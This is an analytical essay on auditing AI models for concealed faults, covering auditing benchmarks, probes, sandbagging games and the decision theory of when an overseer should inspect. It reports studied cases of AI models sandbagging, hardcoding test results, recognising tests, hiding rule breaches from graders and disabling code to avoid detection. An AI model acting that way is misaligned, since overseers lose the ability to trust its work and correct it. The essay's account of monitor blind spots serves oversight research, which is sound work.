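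Agents with an NLA sometimes managed this without access to any training data, and an NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in either case. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits. When agents could search only the early training texts, which included the invented documents, they found the answer almost at once and the NLA added nothing.

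Agents succeeded in only 12% to 15% of audits with an NLA and under 3% without one, according to the technology site Noqta. The grading may have favoured the NLA somewhat, because the researchers added a clause to the marking scheme to credit evidence from internals. They judged that the earlier version undervalued such evidence.

### AuditBench and the value of internal access

AuditBench covers many more faults. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 times on each of its 56 models with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. An audit counts as successful if any of the agent's ten guesses describes the planted behaviour.

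| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Uses internals | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | no | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, with a helper model | no | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated audit | no | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

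The three best tools didn't use internals. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, so the gain came from trying many varied prompts. Steering towards honesty made the agent perform worse, because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating it.

Tools that use internals helped on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind of training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. In one favourable case, ordinary conversation exposed a model's scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. Sparse autoencoders exposed it in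 8 and activation oracles in 14, but two of the helper-model tools exposed it in 15.

Even when a tool finds the right evidence, the agent may not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Its features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed up on that evidence, so the results depend on the agent as well as the tool.

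Karvonen and colleagues report a better result for inspecting internals on a narrower task, in which models give hints about a secret word but never say it. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, it matched or beat the best method that didn't use internals.

AuditBench doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which an overseer needs. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so nobody knows how often the agent would convincingly report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Even in a successful audit, most of the ten guesses are normally wrong, and an overseer who didn't know which were right would have to investigate each one.

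### The sandbagging games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both sound models and models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test. One team prepared three sound models and two sandbagging ones. To mislead the auditors, it gave two of the sound models and one of the sandbagging models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to tell the sound models from the sandbagging ones, first with 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, then with another 80 hours and permission to train them.

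| | Sandbagging models flagged | Sound models flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase (160 hours) | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Second phase (80 more hours) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

After the first phase, the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbagging models. In the second phase they caught Cedar but dropped their correct suspicion of Oak, the other sandbagging model, because they had no time to run the training experiment that would probably have exposed it.

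If these counts were reliable estimates, a flag in the first phase would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 1, or 0.5, and would be evidence that a model was sound. Five models are far too few to estimate such rates, as Taylor and colleagues say, and the first team deliberately chose habits that would look suspicious. But the result shows that 48 person-hours per model don't guarantee a useful verdict.

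Probes for deception would have improved the first-phase verdicts somewhat. They correctly indicated sandbagging in one model, but the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the auditors didn't trust the results enough to rely on them. The most effective technique was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test, which restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer who only wants to measure a model's true ability can apply it to every model without deciding which ones were sandbagging.

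### Why finding nothing doesn't show absence

Suppose an inspector looks for a feature of concealed failure in the coding agent's activations and finds none. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, has a formal account of what follows. His partition theory describes an observer by the way it sorts situations into groups that it can't tell apart. Let φ(s) be the model's internal representation of situation s, and let p be the instrument that reads it. Then

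if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

because a fixed instrument can't give two different readings of the same representation. The reverse doesn't hold. If s₁ is a task with a concealed failure, s₂ is a sound task, and the instrument gives the same reading for both, the model may represent them identically, or the instrument may have lost the difference. A negative finding proves absence only if the instrument loses nothing of what it reads.

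All the instruments described here lose information. An NLA that scores 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and it usually reads a single layer. In the hidden-objective audit, an NLA trained on a layer near the middle of the model produced terms for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits but didn't produce those terms. An inspector who had used only the later layer could have missed the connection between the habits and reward-model bias.

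Sampling loses more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the activations at 50 random tokens of a reply. If signs of a fault appear at a share q of the tokens, the probability of missing all of them is about

(1 − q)^50

This is 8% at q = 5%, but 61% at q = 1%. The problem occurred in a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA detected this suspicion less often than simply reading the text did, apparently because the remark was only a small part of a long reply.

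Mahran shows that a second instrument helps only if it distinguishes between situations that give the same reading on the first. Two instruments that read the same layer may well miss the same things.

The theorem concerns proof, but an overseer can often act on weaker evidence. A clean result still lowers the probability of a fault if the inspection was likely to find one. Suppose the inspection of a flagged coding task found 58% of faults, like the best tool in AuditBench, and never raised a false alarm. A clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.42 and lower the probability of a fault from 23% to 11%. At 22% sensitivity, the average for AuditBench's hardest group of models, it would lower the probability only to 19%. The value of a clean result therefore depends heavily on the inspection's sensitivity, which inspectors seldom know. AuditBench's rates are for whole models with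 hidden habits, so they don't estimate the sensitivity of an inspection of one task.

### From planted faults to faults that arise by themselves

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow additional training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by testing on models whose additional training was mostly ordinary conversation.

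There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might leave traces in its chain of thought. But it might also resist attempts to restore its performance, unlike the models Taylor and colleagues trained.

In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending only on how the researchers had planted and concealed the same 14 behaviours. Because the method of planting and concealment can more than halve the success rate, a rate measured on planted faults is weak evidence of the rate on natural ones.

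Inspections have helped explain some naturally occurring faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied, which led the researchers to look for faulty training examples. They found English translations of prompts paired with untranslated answers. This is strong confirmation, because the training data is independent of the NLA. But successes like this don't give an accuracy rate, because nobody can count the natural faults that the same instruments missed.

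### What a developer inspects before release

Anthropic combines these instruments when it audits its own models. Before releasing Opus 4.6, it investigated cases in which the model ignored a tool's output. In one case, researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

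They also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so, since a model may behave better in a test it recognises than in real use. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Noqta gives rates of about 16% for a test involving destructive code and 26% for a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. The signs also appeared in two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

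The rates moved in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model's activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure is suitable for comparing evaluations. They say a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

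The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which includes the case of the self-disabling code, contains another example. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, and the model's visible output contained no such reasoning. In the case of the self-disabling code, Bazzani and Mossing recount that the descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The features active at the time agree with this, but the agreement is weaker support than two independent methods would give, because the NLA and the tool that identifies features both learn by reconstructing the same model's activations. In both cases the strongest evidence is the code itself, which anyone can read.

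### Whether evidence from internals persuades

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from an AI system's internals alone will rarely convince people to take strong action. Suppose a well-tested method indicates that the system's proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is no accident, but nobody can understand how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. The essay predicts that the people in charge would want to see behaviour they could recognise as bad before shutting the system down.

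The sandbagging game gives this some support. The auditors were specialists and their probes were right about one of the models, but the auditors set the scores aside because they found them hard to interpret and calibrate. Their caution was reasonable, because the same probes raised false alarms on models that weren't sandbagging.

FAR.AI's Deception Team argues for inspecting a model's internals, though it doesn't address the essay directly. If a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its answers may not reveal the goal. The team built a model that uses the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question and denies having this goal. The example is less clear than it seems, because anyone who compares enough physics answers could notice the word. The argument is stronger for a model that hasn't yet acted on its goal. Mahran's theory supports it in the extreme case where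 a model imitates a weaker one exactly, which no one can detect from behaviour. The team also concedes that a probe may fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on, which gives a decision-maker a good reason to hesitate.

One reader of the Redwood essay replied that researchers should learn to explain clearly why a suspicious probe score is alarming. Better explanations would help, but they couldn't make up for an unknown false-alarm rate.

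Redwood's essay allows several uses for evidence from internals. It can lead investigators to an input on which the system visibly misbehaves, or help them choose between explanations of something the system has already done. Staff who find the evidence convincing can take extra precautions, and a company can commit in advance to act on a certain result. With Opus 4.6's Russian answers, for example, evidence from internals led to the faulty translations behind them, which anyone could check.

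Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the size of the decision. Withdrawing a model from use is expensive and requires the agreement of many people, some of whom will distrust any reading of activations. The company with the coding agent only has to decide whether to hold back one task, and its overseer can do that based on a probability.

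## When is one inspection worth its price?

The overseer can't decide whether to hold back a task from a probability alone, because the two possible mistakes lead to different losses. Let L be the loss from letting a faulty system continue and S the loss from stopping a sound one. We measure both in units of the price of one inspection, so an inspection costs c = 1. In the coding-agent example, suppose a concealed failure costs the company L = 100 and interrupting a sound task costs it S = 10.

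### Deciding without an inspection

At belief p, continuing has an expected loss of pL and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − p)S. Stopping is better when

p > S / (L + S)

With these numbers the threshold is 10/110, or 9.1%. The overseer should therefore stop the agent after an alarm, when the belief is 23%, and let it continue after silence, when the belief is 0.4%.

L should include only losses that stopping would prevent. *Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) gives the example of a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. The risk of death from a clot is 10% without treatment and 2% with it, so wrongly withholding treatment raises the risk of death by 8 percentage points. Treating a patient who has no clot carries a 1% risk of fatal bleeding. The doctor should treat when the probability of a clot exceeds 1/(8 + 1), or 11.1%. Similarly, if the coding agent has already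 deleted a customer's files when the alarm comes, L should exclude that loss because stopping the agent can't undo it.

### The value of changing a decision

The engineer Ronald Howard gave the theory its name. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, considers the probabilities and the economic stakes of a decision together, which makes it possible to put a number on the reduction of any uncertainty. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give a formal version for evaluators who know less than the AI system they are judging. Let a₀ be the action that looks best without the information, and U(a) the payoff of action a. Before its price is deducted, a result i is worth

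max over a of E[U(a) | i] − E[U(a₀) | i]

This quantity is zero whenever a₀ is still the best action after the result. Someone deciding whether to buy the information doesn't know the result yet, so they have to average the quantity over all possible results.

For the coding agent, suppose the inspection has a sensitivity s of 80% and a false-alarm rate f of 5%, and that its errors are independent of the indicator's. After an alarm, a₀ is to stop. The inspection flags 22% of the tasks with an alarm, but the overseer would have stopped those anyway, so flagging them gains nothing. It clears the other 78%, for which the belief falls from 23% to 6.0%. The overseer now lets those tasks continue, which reduces the expected loss on each from 9.4 to 6.0. Reducing the loss by 3.4 on 78% of the tasks gives an average gain of 2.6 per inspection, which is more than the price of 1.

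After silence, even a free inspection of the task would be worthless. A flag would raise the belief only from 0.4% to 6.2%, still below 9.1%, so the overseer would let the agent continue whatever the result. (The calculation leaves out any faults that the prospect of inspection might deter.)

A weak inspection can also be worthless after an alarm. In the earlier example with 58% sensitivity, the overseer's belief was still 11% after the inspection cleared a task, so the overseer would stop the task anyway. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, sensitivity must exceed 69% for the inspection to have any value, and 73% for it to be worth a price of 1.

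### The two testing thresholds

An overseer who inspects and then follows the result has an expected loss of

c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fS

The three terms are the price, the faults that the inspection misses and the sound tasks that it wrongly flags. Inspecting becomes better than continuing where this sum equals pL. Collecting the terms with p gives p(sL + fS) = c + fS, so the lower threshold is

(c + fS) / (sL + fS)

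Inspecting stops being better than stopping at once where the sum equals (1 − p)S. Solving for p gives the upper threshold:

((1 − f)S − c) / ((1 − f)S + (1 − s)L)

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived a similar pair of thresholds for doctors. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is between them. Habbema's patient can have an X-ray of the veins that settles the diagnosis but carries a 0.2% risk of death. Putting L = 8, S = 1, c = 0.2, s = 1 and f = 0 into the formulas gives his thresholds of 2.5% and 80%.

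For the coding agent, the thresholds are 1.5/80.5 and 8.5/29.5, or 1.9% and 28.8%. The belief after an alarm (23%) lies between them, and the belief after silence (0.4%) lies below both.

An inspection is worth most at the belief where the overseer would otherwise be undecided between continuing and stopping. Its value there is

(s − f) × LS / (L + S)

which comes to 6.8 for the coding agent. If the price were higher than that, there would be no belief at which the inspection was worth buying. At 23% it is worth only 2.6, because the case for stopping is already fairly strong.

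### Four policies for the coding agent

The expected results over 10,000 tasks are:

| Policy | Faulty tasks let through | Sound tasks stopped | Inspections | Loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop or inspect | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stop after every alarm | 40 | 198 | 0 | 0.598 |
| Inspect after alarms | 52 | 10 | 258 | 0.556 |
| Inspect everything | 20 | 495 | 10,000 | 1.695 |

Inspecting after alarms is the best of the four, though it lets through 12 more concealed failures than stopping after every alarm. Those failures cost 1,200 and the inspections cost 258, but about 188 more sound tasks finish, which saves 1,881. The net saving is 423, or 0.042 per task. At this belief, the company pays for inspections mainly so that sound tasks can finish.

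Inspecting everything costs more than doing nothing. The inspections alone cost 1.00 per task, as much as the concealed failures would have cost.

The best policy still leaves a loss of 0.556, of which 0.4 comes from the 40 faults that the indicator missed and nobody inspected. A perfect inspection of every alarm, at the same price, would lower the loss only to 0.426. An indicator that caught 80% of faults instead of 60%, with no more false alarms, would lower it to 0.398 even with the imperfect inspection. So if the company has money for one improvement, it should consider the indicator first.

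### What the overseer does after an alarm

The policies above respond to a flag by stopping the task. A different response can make the same check more valuable or even harmful, as Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show for agents that start again from scratch after an alarm. In their calculation, half of all attempts would succeed if left alone. The monitor flags 90% of the attempts that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed, so it is 90% accurate. If a new attempt succeeds with probability r in the time left, restarting after every alarm changes the success rate by

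0.5 × 0.9 × r − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − r) = 0.5r − 0.05

At r = 0 this loses five percentage points, and at r = 0.8 it gains 35, although the monitor's accuracy is the same in both cases. Gao cites a real example in which a critic, a model that judges an agent's work, had an AUROC of 0.94 but reduced the agent's success once its alarms led to interventions.

Jain and Vedam also looked for this effect in recorded runs of coding agents, using a fixed cutoff instead of a trained monitor. Restarting after 16 calls to the model appeared to raise GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.29 percentage points, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt on one task. The same cutoff lowered a DeepSeek model's success rate by 42.29 points. They then compared restarting with continuing on individual tasks at several moments, with five recorded attempts per task and model. Their test could not establish which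 was better in any of the 103 comparisons, and it was designed to abstain in such cases. Five attempts are very few, and a less cautious test might have settled some of the comparisons. An overseer therefore needs evidence for the losses in the formulas as well as for the accuracy of the check.

### When the base rate is different or unknown

The best policy for the coding agent changes several times as faults become more common:

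| Share of tasks that are faulty | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06% | continue | continue |
| 0.06% to 1.3% | inspect | continue |
| 1.3% to 4.4% | stop | continue |
| 4.4% to 49.8% | stop | inspect |
| Above 49.8% | stop | stop |

At a base rate of 0.1%, an alarm raises the overseer's belief to only 2.9%. That justifies an inspection but not stopping, so the indicator is useful only in combination with an inspection. At a base rate of 5%, an alarm raises the belief to 61%, and the overseer should stop at once. Without an alarm, the belief falls to 2.1%, so the tasks worth inspecting are the ones the indicator did not flag.

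The example's base rate of 1% is close to the boundary of 1.3%, and a company would rarely know its own rate that precisely. Small errors near the boundary do little harm, because the two actions are about equally good there. Large errors are harder to rule out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates how many audits it takes to find at least one failure, using the same formula as for at least one false alarm in repeated checks. If 25% of audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits are enough for 99% certainty. At the coding agent's 1%, it would take 459 audits, or 574 if each audit caught only 80% of faults.

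An overseer who wants to skip inspections altogether needs even more evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a study of how long workers should check AI output, gives the rule that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below q takes about 3/q audits in a row without a failure. The company could safely ignore the indicator's alarms only if the base rate were below 0.06%, and showing that would take about 4,700 clean audits.

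Those audits would also go out of date. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) models a firm that estimates its agents' reliability, and the variance of that estimate grows steadily between batches of evaluations. The value of a batch is how much the firm reduces its expected loss by choosing repairs after seeing the results instead of before. Inspecting a few silent tasks can therefore be worth the price because it helps estimate the base rate, even though the results would not change what happens to those tasks.

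### When both checks make the same mistakes

The figures so far assume that the indicator and the inspection err independently given the state. A sound task that triggers the indicator must be no more likely than any other sound task to trigger the inspection, and the same must hold among faulty tasks. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024), a paper on medical tests, calls this assumption unrealistic and uses a 1985 model by Vacek that drops it. If the two checks have sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, the probability that both raise an alarm is

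- for a faulty case, s₁s₂ + ε₁
- for a sound case, f₁f₂ + ε₀

where ε₁ and ε₀ are the covariances, which are zero if the errors are independent.

A small ε₀ is enough to make the coding agent's inspection not worth doing. Suppose tasks in which the agent repaired a failed step often trigger the indicator and also tend to mislead the inspection. If the inspection wrongly flags more than 26% of the sound tasks that triggered the indicator, stopping at once is better than inspecting. A covariance of only 0.004, or a correlation of 0.14, is enough to reach that threshold. The inspection's false-alarm rate over all sound tasks could still be 5%, so testing it on ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal the problem.

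Among faulty tasks, dependence between the indicator and the inspection can make inspecting more useful after an alarm and less useful after silence. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) explains that two tests often agree because both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. If concealed failures are like this, the inspection might catch 95% of the faults that the indicator flagged but only 57.5% of those it missed, which is still 80% overall. Inspecting alarms would then be worth more than calculated above, but at a base rate of 5%, inspecting silent tasks would no longer be worth the price. The same paper notes that dependence can also be negative, when two tests detect different groups of cases. An overseer looking for faults that the indicator missed would want an inspection of that kind.

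AI systems share errors with the AI systems they check, which can weaken the check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In the visual tasks in *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026), a second call to GPT-6.1 caught 17% of the misses from its first call. A cheaper, different model caught 61%, although it also flagged more items.

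Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The difference between the models may not explain the gain, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, and a lightweight outside model did no better than the original. The records of the same-model reviews are also transcriptions, not raw output.

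Ignoring the dependence between two medical tests biases estimates of their combined accuracy, according to *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026). An overseer can avoid this bias by measuring the inspection's error rates on tasks that the indicator has flagged, since the inspection will be used on those tasks.

### When the loss is catastrophic or can't be measured

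If the overseer has only a rough idea of L, Habbema suggests working out how much the answer depends on it. For example, if the benefit of treating a clot is between 5 and 15 times the risk of treating a healthy patient, the treatment threshold lies between about 6% and 16%, and the doctor's decision is difficult only when the probability of a clot falls within that range.

For the coding agent, inspecting after alarms and continuing after silence is the best policy for any L from about 7 to 135. From 135 to about 456, the overseer should stop after an alarm without inspecting. Above 456, silent tasks are worth inspecting too. The company therefore only needs to judge which of these ranges the loss from a concealed failure falls in. Lijo likewise reports the threshold at which the decision changes instead of assigning a value to errors. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through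 three more defects per hundred tasks is worth using only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

When L is above about 10,300, the calculated best choice is to stop the agent even if the inspection raises no alarm, which amounts to not using the agent. The inspection misses 20% of faults, and at that L the expected loss from those misses exceeds the value of the work. As L grows, the upper threshold falls towards zero unless the sensitivity is 100%. Buying more inspections at the same sensitivity doesn't solve this.

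For a catastrophe, it may be impossible to measure either L or its probability, and multiplying two guesses can justify almost any policy. The overseer could instead set a limit on the probability of missing a fault, say one in 100,000 per task. A silent task has a 0.4% chance of being faulty, so the inspection would need a sensitivity of about 99.8%. None of the published inspections described earlier has shown a sensitivity close to that, so in practice such a limit would rule out relying on them.

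Whether an inspection is worth its price also depends on whose losses L includes. In the economic model of *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), buyers inspect work only if their own benefit covers the cost, even when society would gain much more. Suppose a concealed failure costs the company 100, but the total cost to the company and its customers is 500. Inspecting silent tasks would then be worth the price for the company and its customers together, but the company wouldn't do it unless a contract or law made it bear the customers' losses.

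### Trusting too much and trusting too little

An overseer can also overestimate or underestimate how reliable the AI system is. Lijo's model compares the two mistakes for a worker who checks drafts written by an AI system and can choose how long to spend on each. With probability p, a draft contains a defect. A worker who checks for V minutes finds an existing defect with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ)

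where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A defect costs R minutes to repair if the worker finds it and L minutes if not. The worker should go on checking until another minute saves less than a minute of expected loss, which happens at

V = κ × ln( p(L − R)/κ )

If p is below κ/(L − R), checking isn't worthwhile. With κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, that limit is about 0.85%.

Now suppose that the worker believes the defect rate is m times lower than it really is. As long as the worker still does some checking, the total loss, including the later cost of missed defects, rises by

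κ(m − 1 − ln m)

Underestimating the rate tenfold loses 6.7κ minutes per draft, while overestimating it tenfold (m = 0.1) loses only 1.4κ. With the optimal amount of checking, the defects that still get through add an expected κ minutes. Underestimating the rate saves 2.3κ minutes of checking but raises the expected time added by missed defects to 10κ. Overestimating it adds 2.3κ minutes of checking and lowers that expected time to 0.1κ. With κ = 5, the two mistakes lose about 33 and 7 minutes per draft.

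Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. When 30% of the drafts had an error and the reviewer knew this, it missed none. When it was told instead that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief on average, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added an average loss of 135 minutes from missed errors. Warning the reviewer that the stated rate was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it repeated the warning and then checked nothing. The experiment covers only one AI model and planted errors. The reviewer also nearly always checked either everything or nothing, whereas the prediction assumes that checking time can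 vary gradually.

The asymmetry depends heavily on that assumption. The coding agent's overseer can only buy an inspection or not, and can't make one a little longer. Here the asymmetry is reversed. If the true base rate is 1% and the overseer believes it is 0.1%, the overseer still inspects after alarms, so the mistake adds no loss. If the overseer believes it is 10%, the overseer stops after every alarm and inspects all 9,742 silent tasks, and the loss per task more than triples, from 0.556 to 1.737. Lijo advises people who can't avoid being wrong about a model to be "wrong in the paranoid direction". That is good advice when distrust adds a few minutes to each check, but not when it leads the overseer to buy thousands of unnecessary inspections.

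## How should inspections be spread over many cases and over time?

An overseer can use the testing thresholds to work out which inspections are worth their price. A company with 10,000 tasks may still be unable to pay for all of those inspections, so its overseer also has to decide which to do first.

### Ranking cases under a fixed budget

The net benefit of an inspection depends on the belief p that the task is faulty. At beliefs below S/(L + S), the overseer would otherwise let the task continue, and the net benefit is

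psL − (1 − p)fS − c

At higher beliefs, the overseer would otherwise stop the task, and the net benefit is

(1 − p)(1 − f)S − p(1 − s)L − c

The benefit of an inspection rises with p until p reaches S/(L + S), where stopping and continuing are equally good for the overseer, and then falls. For the coding agent, the benefit peaks at p = 9.1%, where it exceeds the cost of the inspection by 5.8.

With the coding agent's numbers, the benefit of an inspection peaks at a belief of 9.1%. It rises by 0.8 for each percentage point below that and falls by only 0.3 for each point above, so a task at 5% is worth about as much to inspect as a task at 20%. The overseer should therefore rank tasks by net benefit rather than by how close their beliefs are to 9.1%. If inspections differ in price, the overseer should rank them by benefit per unit of price.

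A tight budget has the same effect as a higher price. Suppose the company can afford only the inspections that save at least 4, not counting their price. It then inspects only tasks with beliefs between 5.6% and 18.6%, although inspections are worth their price for beliefs between 1.9% and 28.8%.

So far the coding agent's indicator has only raised an alarm or stayed silent. Suppose it also shows how strong each alarm is, and that its 258 alarms divide as follows:

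| | Faulty | Sound | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alarms | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Weak alarms | 20 | 178 | 10% |

After a strong alarm, the overseer should stop the task without inspecting it, because even a clean result would leave the belief at 30%. Inspections are worth close to the most after weak alarms. If a company with a budget for 100 inspections starts with the most suspicious tasks, it wastes 60 of them on strong alarms and has a net saving of about 161, compared with about 552 if it uses all 100 on weak alarms. Even without a budget limit, stopping after strong alarms and inspecting only the weak ones lowers the loss per task from 0.556 to 0.489. To tell strong alarms from weak ones, the overseer has to use the probe's score instead of reducing it to "alarm" or "silence".

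### The high-stakes probe study

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues ran an early test of routing by a probe's score. They wanted to detect high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a model's answer could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first attempts relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write user messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

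The tests used six existing datasets, including medical transcripts, mental-health texts and conversations in which a model uses tools. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10. The researchers removed texts rated 4 to 7 and texts GPT-4o was unsure about, then balanced each set so that half its texts were high-stakes. Removing the borderline texts probably made the task easier for every monitor.

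The probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as monitors built on language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor 55%. McKenzie and colleagues consider both detection rates too low for a monitor that acts alone. A probe used as a first filter can run at a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, which lets it catch far more high-stakes cases.

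The reported million-fold reduction in compute applies only if the activations are already available. An overseer who had to rerun the 70-billion-parameter model just to obtain them would lose most of that reduction.

The probe made some mistakes that a reader of the text would easily avoid. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It also failed to flag a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering". Adding 32 labelled examples from the test setting to the training data improved the probes noticeably, and with more examples they outperformed the best language-model monitor. The language models didn't receive the same extra training, so that comparison favours the probes.

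McKenzie and colleagues then combined the two kinds of monitor. They ranked all cases by probe score, sent the k% closest to the median to a language model, and averaged its score with the probe's. For most compute budgets, this worked better than either monitor alone. With one eight-billion-parameter monitor, sending only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as sending every case. Even a one-billion-parameter monitor that was worse than the probe improved the results when combined with it, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. Only the strongest monitor gained no accuracy from the combination, though the combination came close to its accuracy with a fraction of the compute.

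### Why the median doesn't suit rare faults

Half of the cases in those test sets were high-stakes, so cases scoring near the median were about equally likely to be high-stakes or low-stakes. A probe is least certain about these cases, and they are the best ones to pass on if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad.

When faults are rare, the median case is an ordinary sound one. Suppose the coding agent's indicator is a score that follows two bell curves of equal width, one for sound tasks and one for faulty ones, with a threshold that still flags 2% of sound tasks and 60% of faulty ones. A task with the median score then has a 0.07% chance of being faulty, and the 1,000 tasks closest to the median would contain less than one faulty task on average. The chance of a fault reaches 9.1% only among the top 2.1% of scores. An inspection band centred on the median would have to cover almost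 96% of all tasks to reach those scores.

The overseer should instead choose the band by the estimated probability of a fault, so that it covers the scores at which an inspection is most valuable. This requires converting scores into probabilities, which takes labelled cases and a reasonable estimate of the base rate. McKenzie and colleagues used the median partly because their probe's scores were poorly calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.5 didn't correspond to a 50% chance. When faults are rare, however, the overseer has to calibrate the scores.

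The width of the band matters too. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), fast text classifiers pass uncertain cases to a slower stage. For toxic text, the best threshold was 0.15 instead of the usual 0.5, so a band of 0.15 on either side covered 0 to 0.30 and sent most texts to the slow stage. Narrowing the band to 0.10–0.20 cut the average delay from 74.5 to 58.6 milliseconds. For the coding agent, the band should be asymmetrical, because inspections are worth their price from 7 percentage points below the 9.1% mark to almost 20 points above it.

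### Cascades in use

A sequence of checks in which an inexpensive one decides which cases go to a more expensive one is called a cascade. If the first check costs c₁ and passes on a share e of cases to a second check that costs c₂, the average cost per case is

c₁ + e × c₂

A cascade's accuracy depends on what the first check is allowed to decide alone. In the simplest design, the first check clears every case it doesn't flag and passes the rest to the second, so the cascade catches a fault only if both checks do. If their errors are independent, the coding agent's indicator and inspection together catch 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of faulty tasks and flag 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of sound ones. Even a perfect inspection could raise the 48% only to 60%, because the indicator clears the other 40% of faulty tasks.

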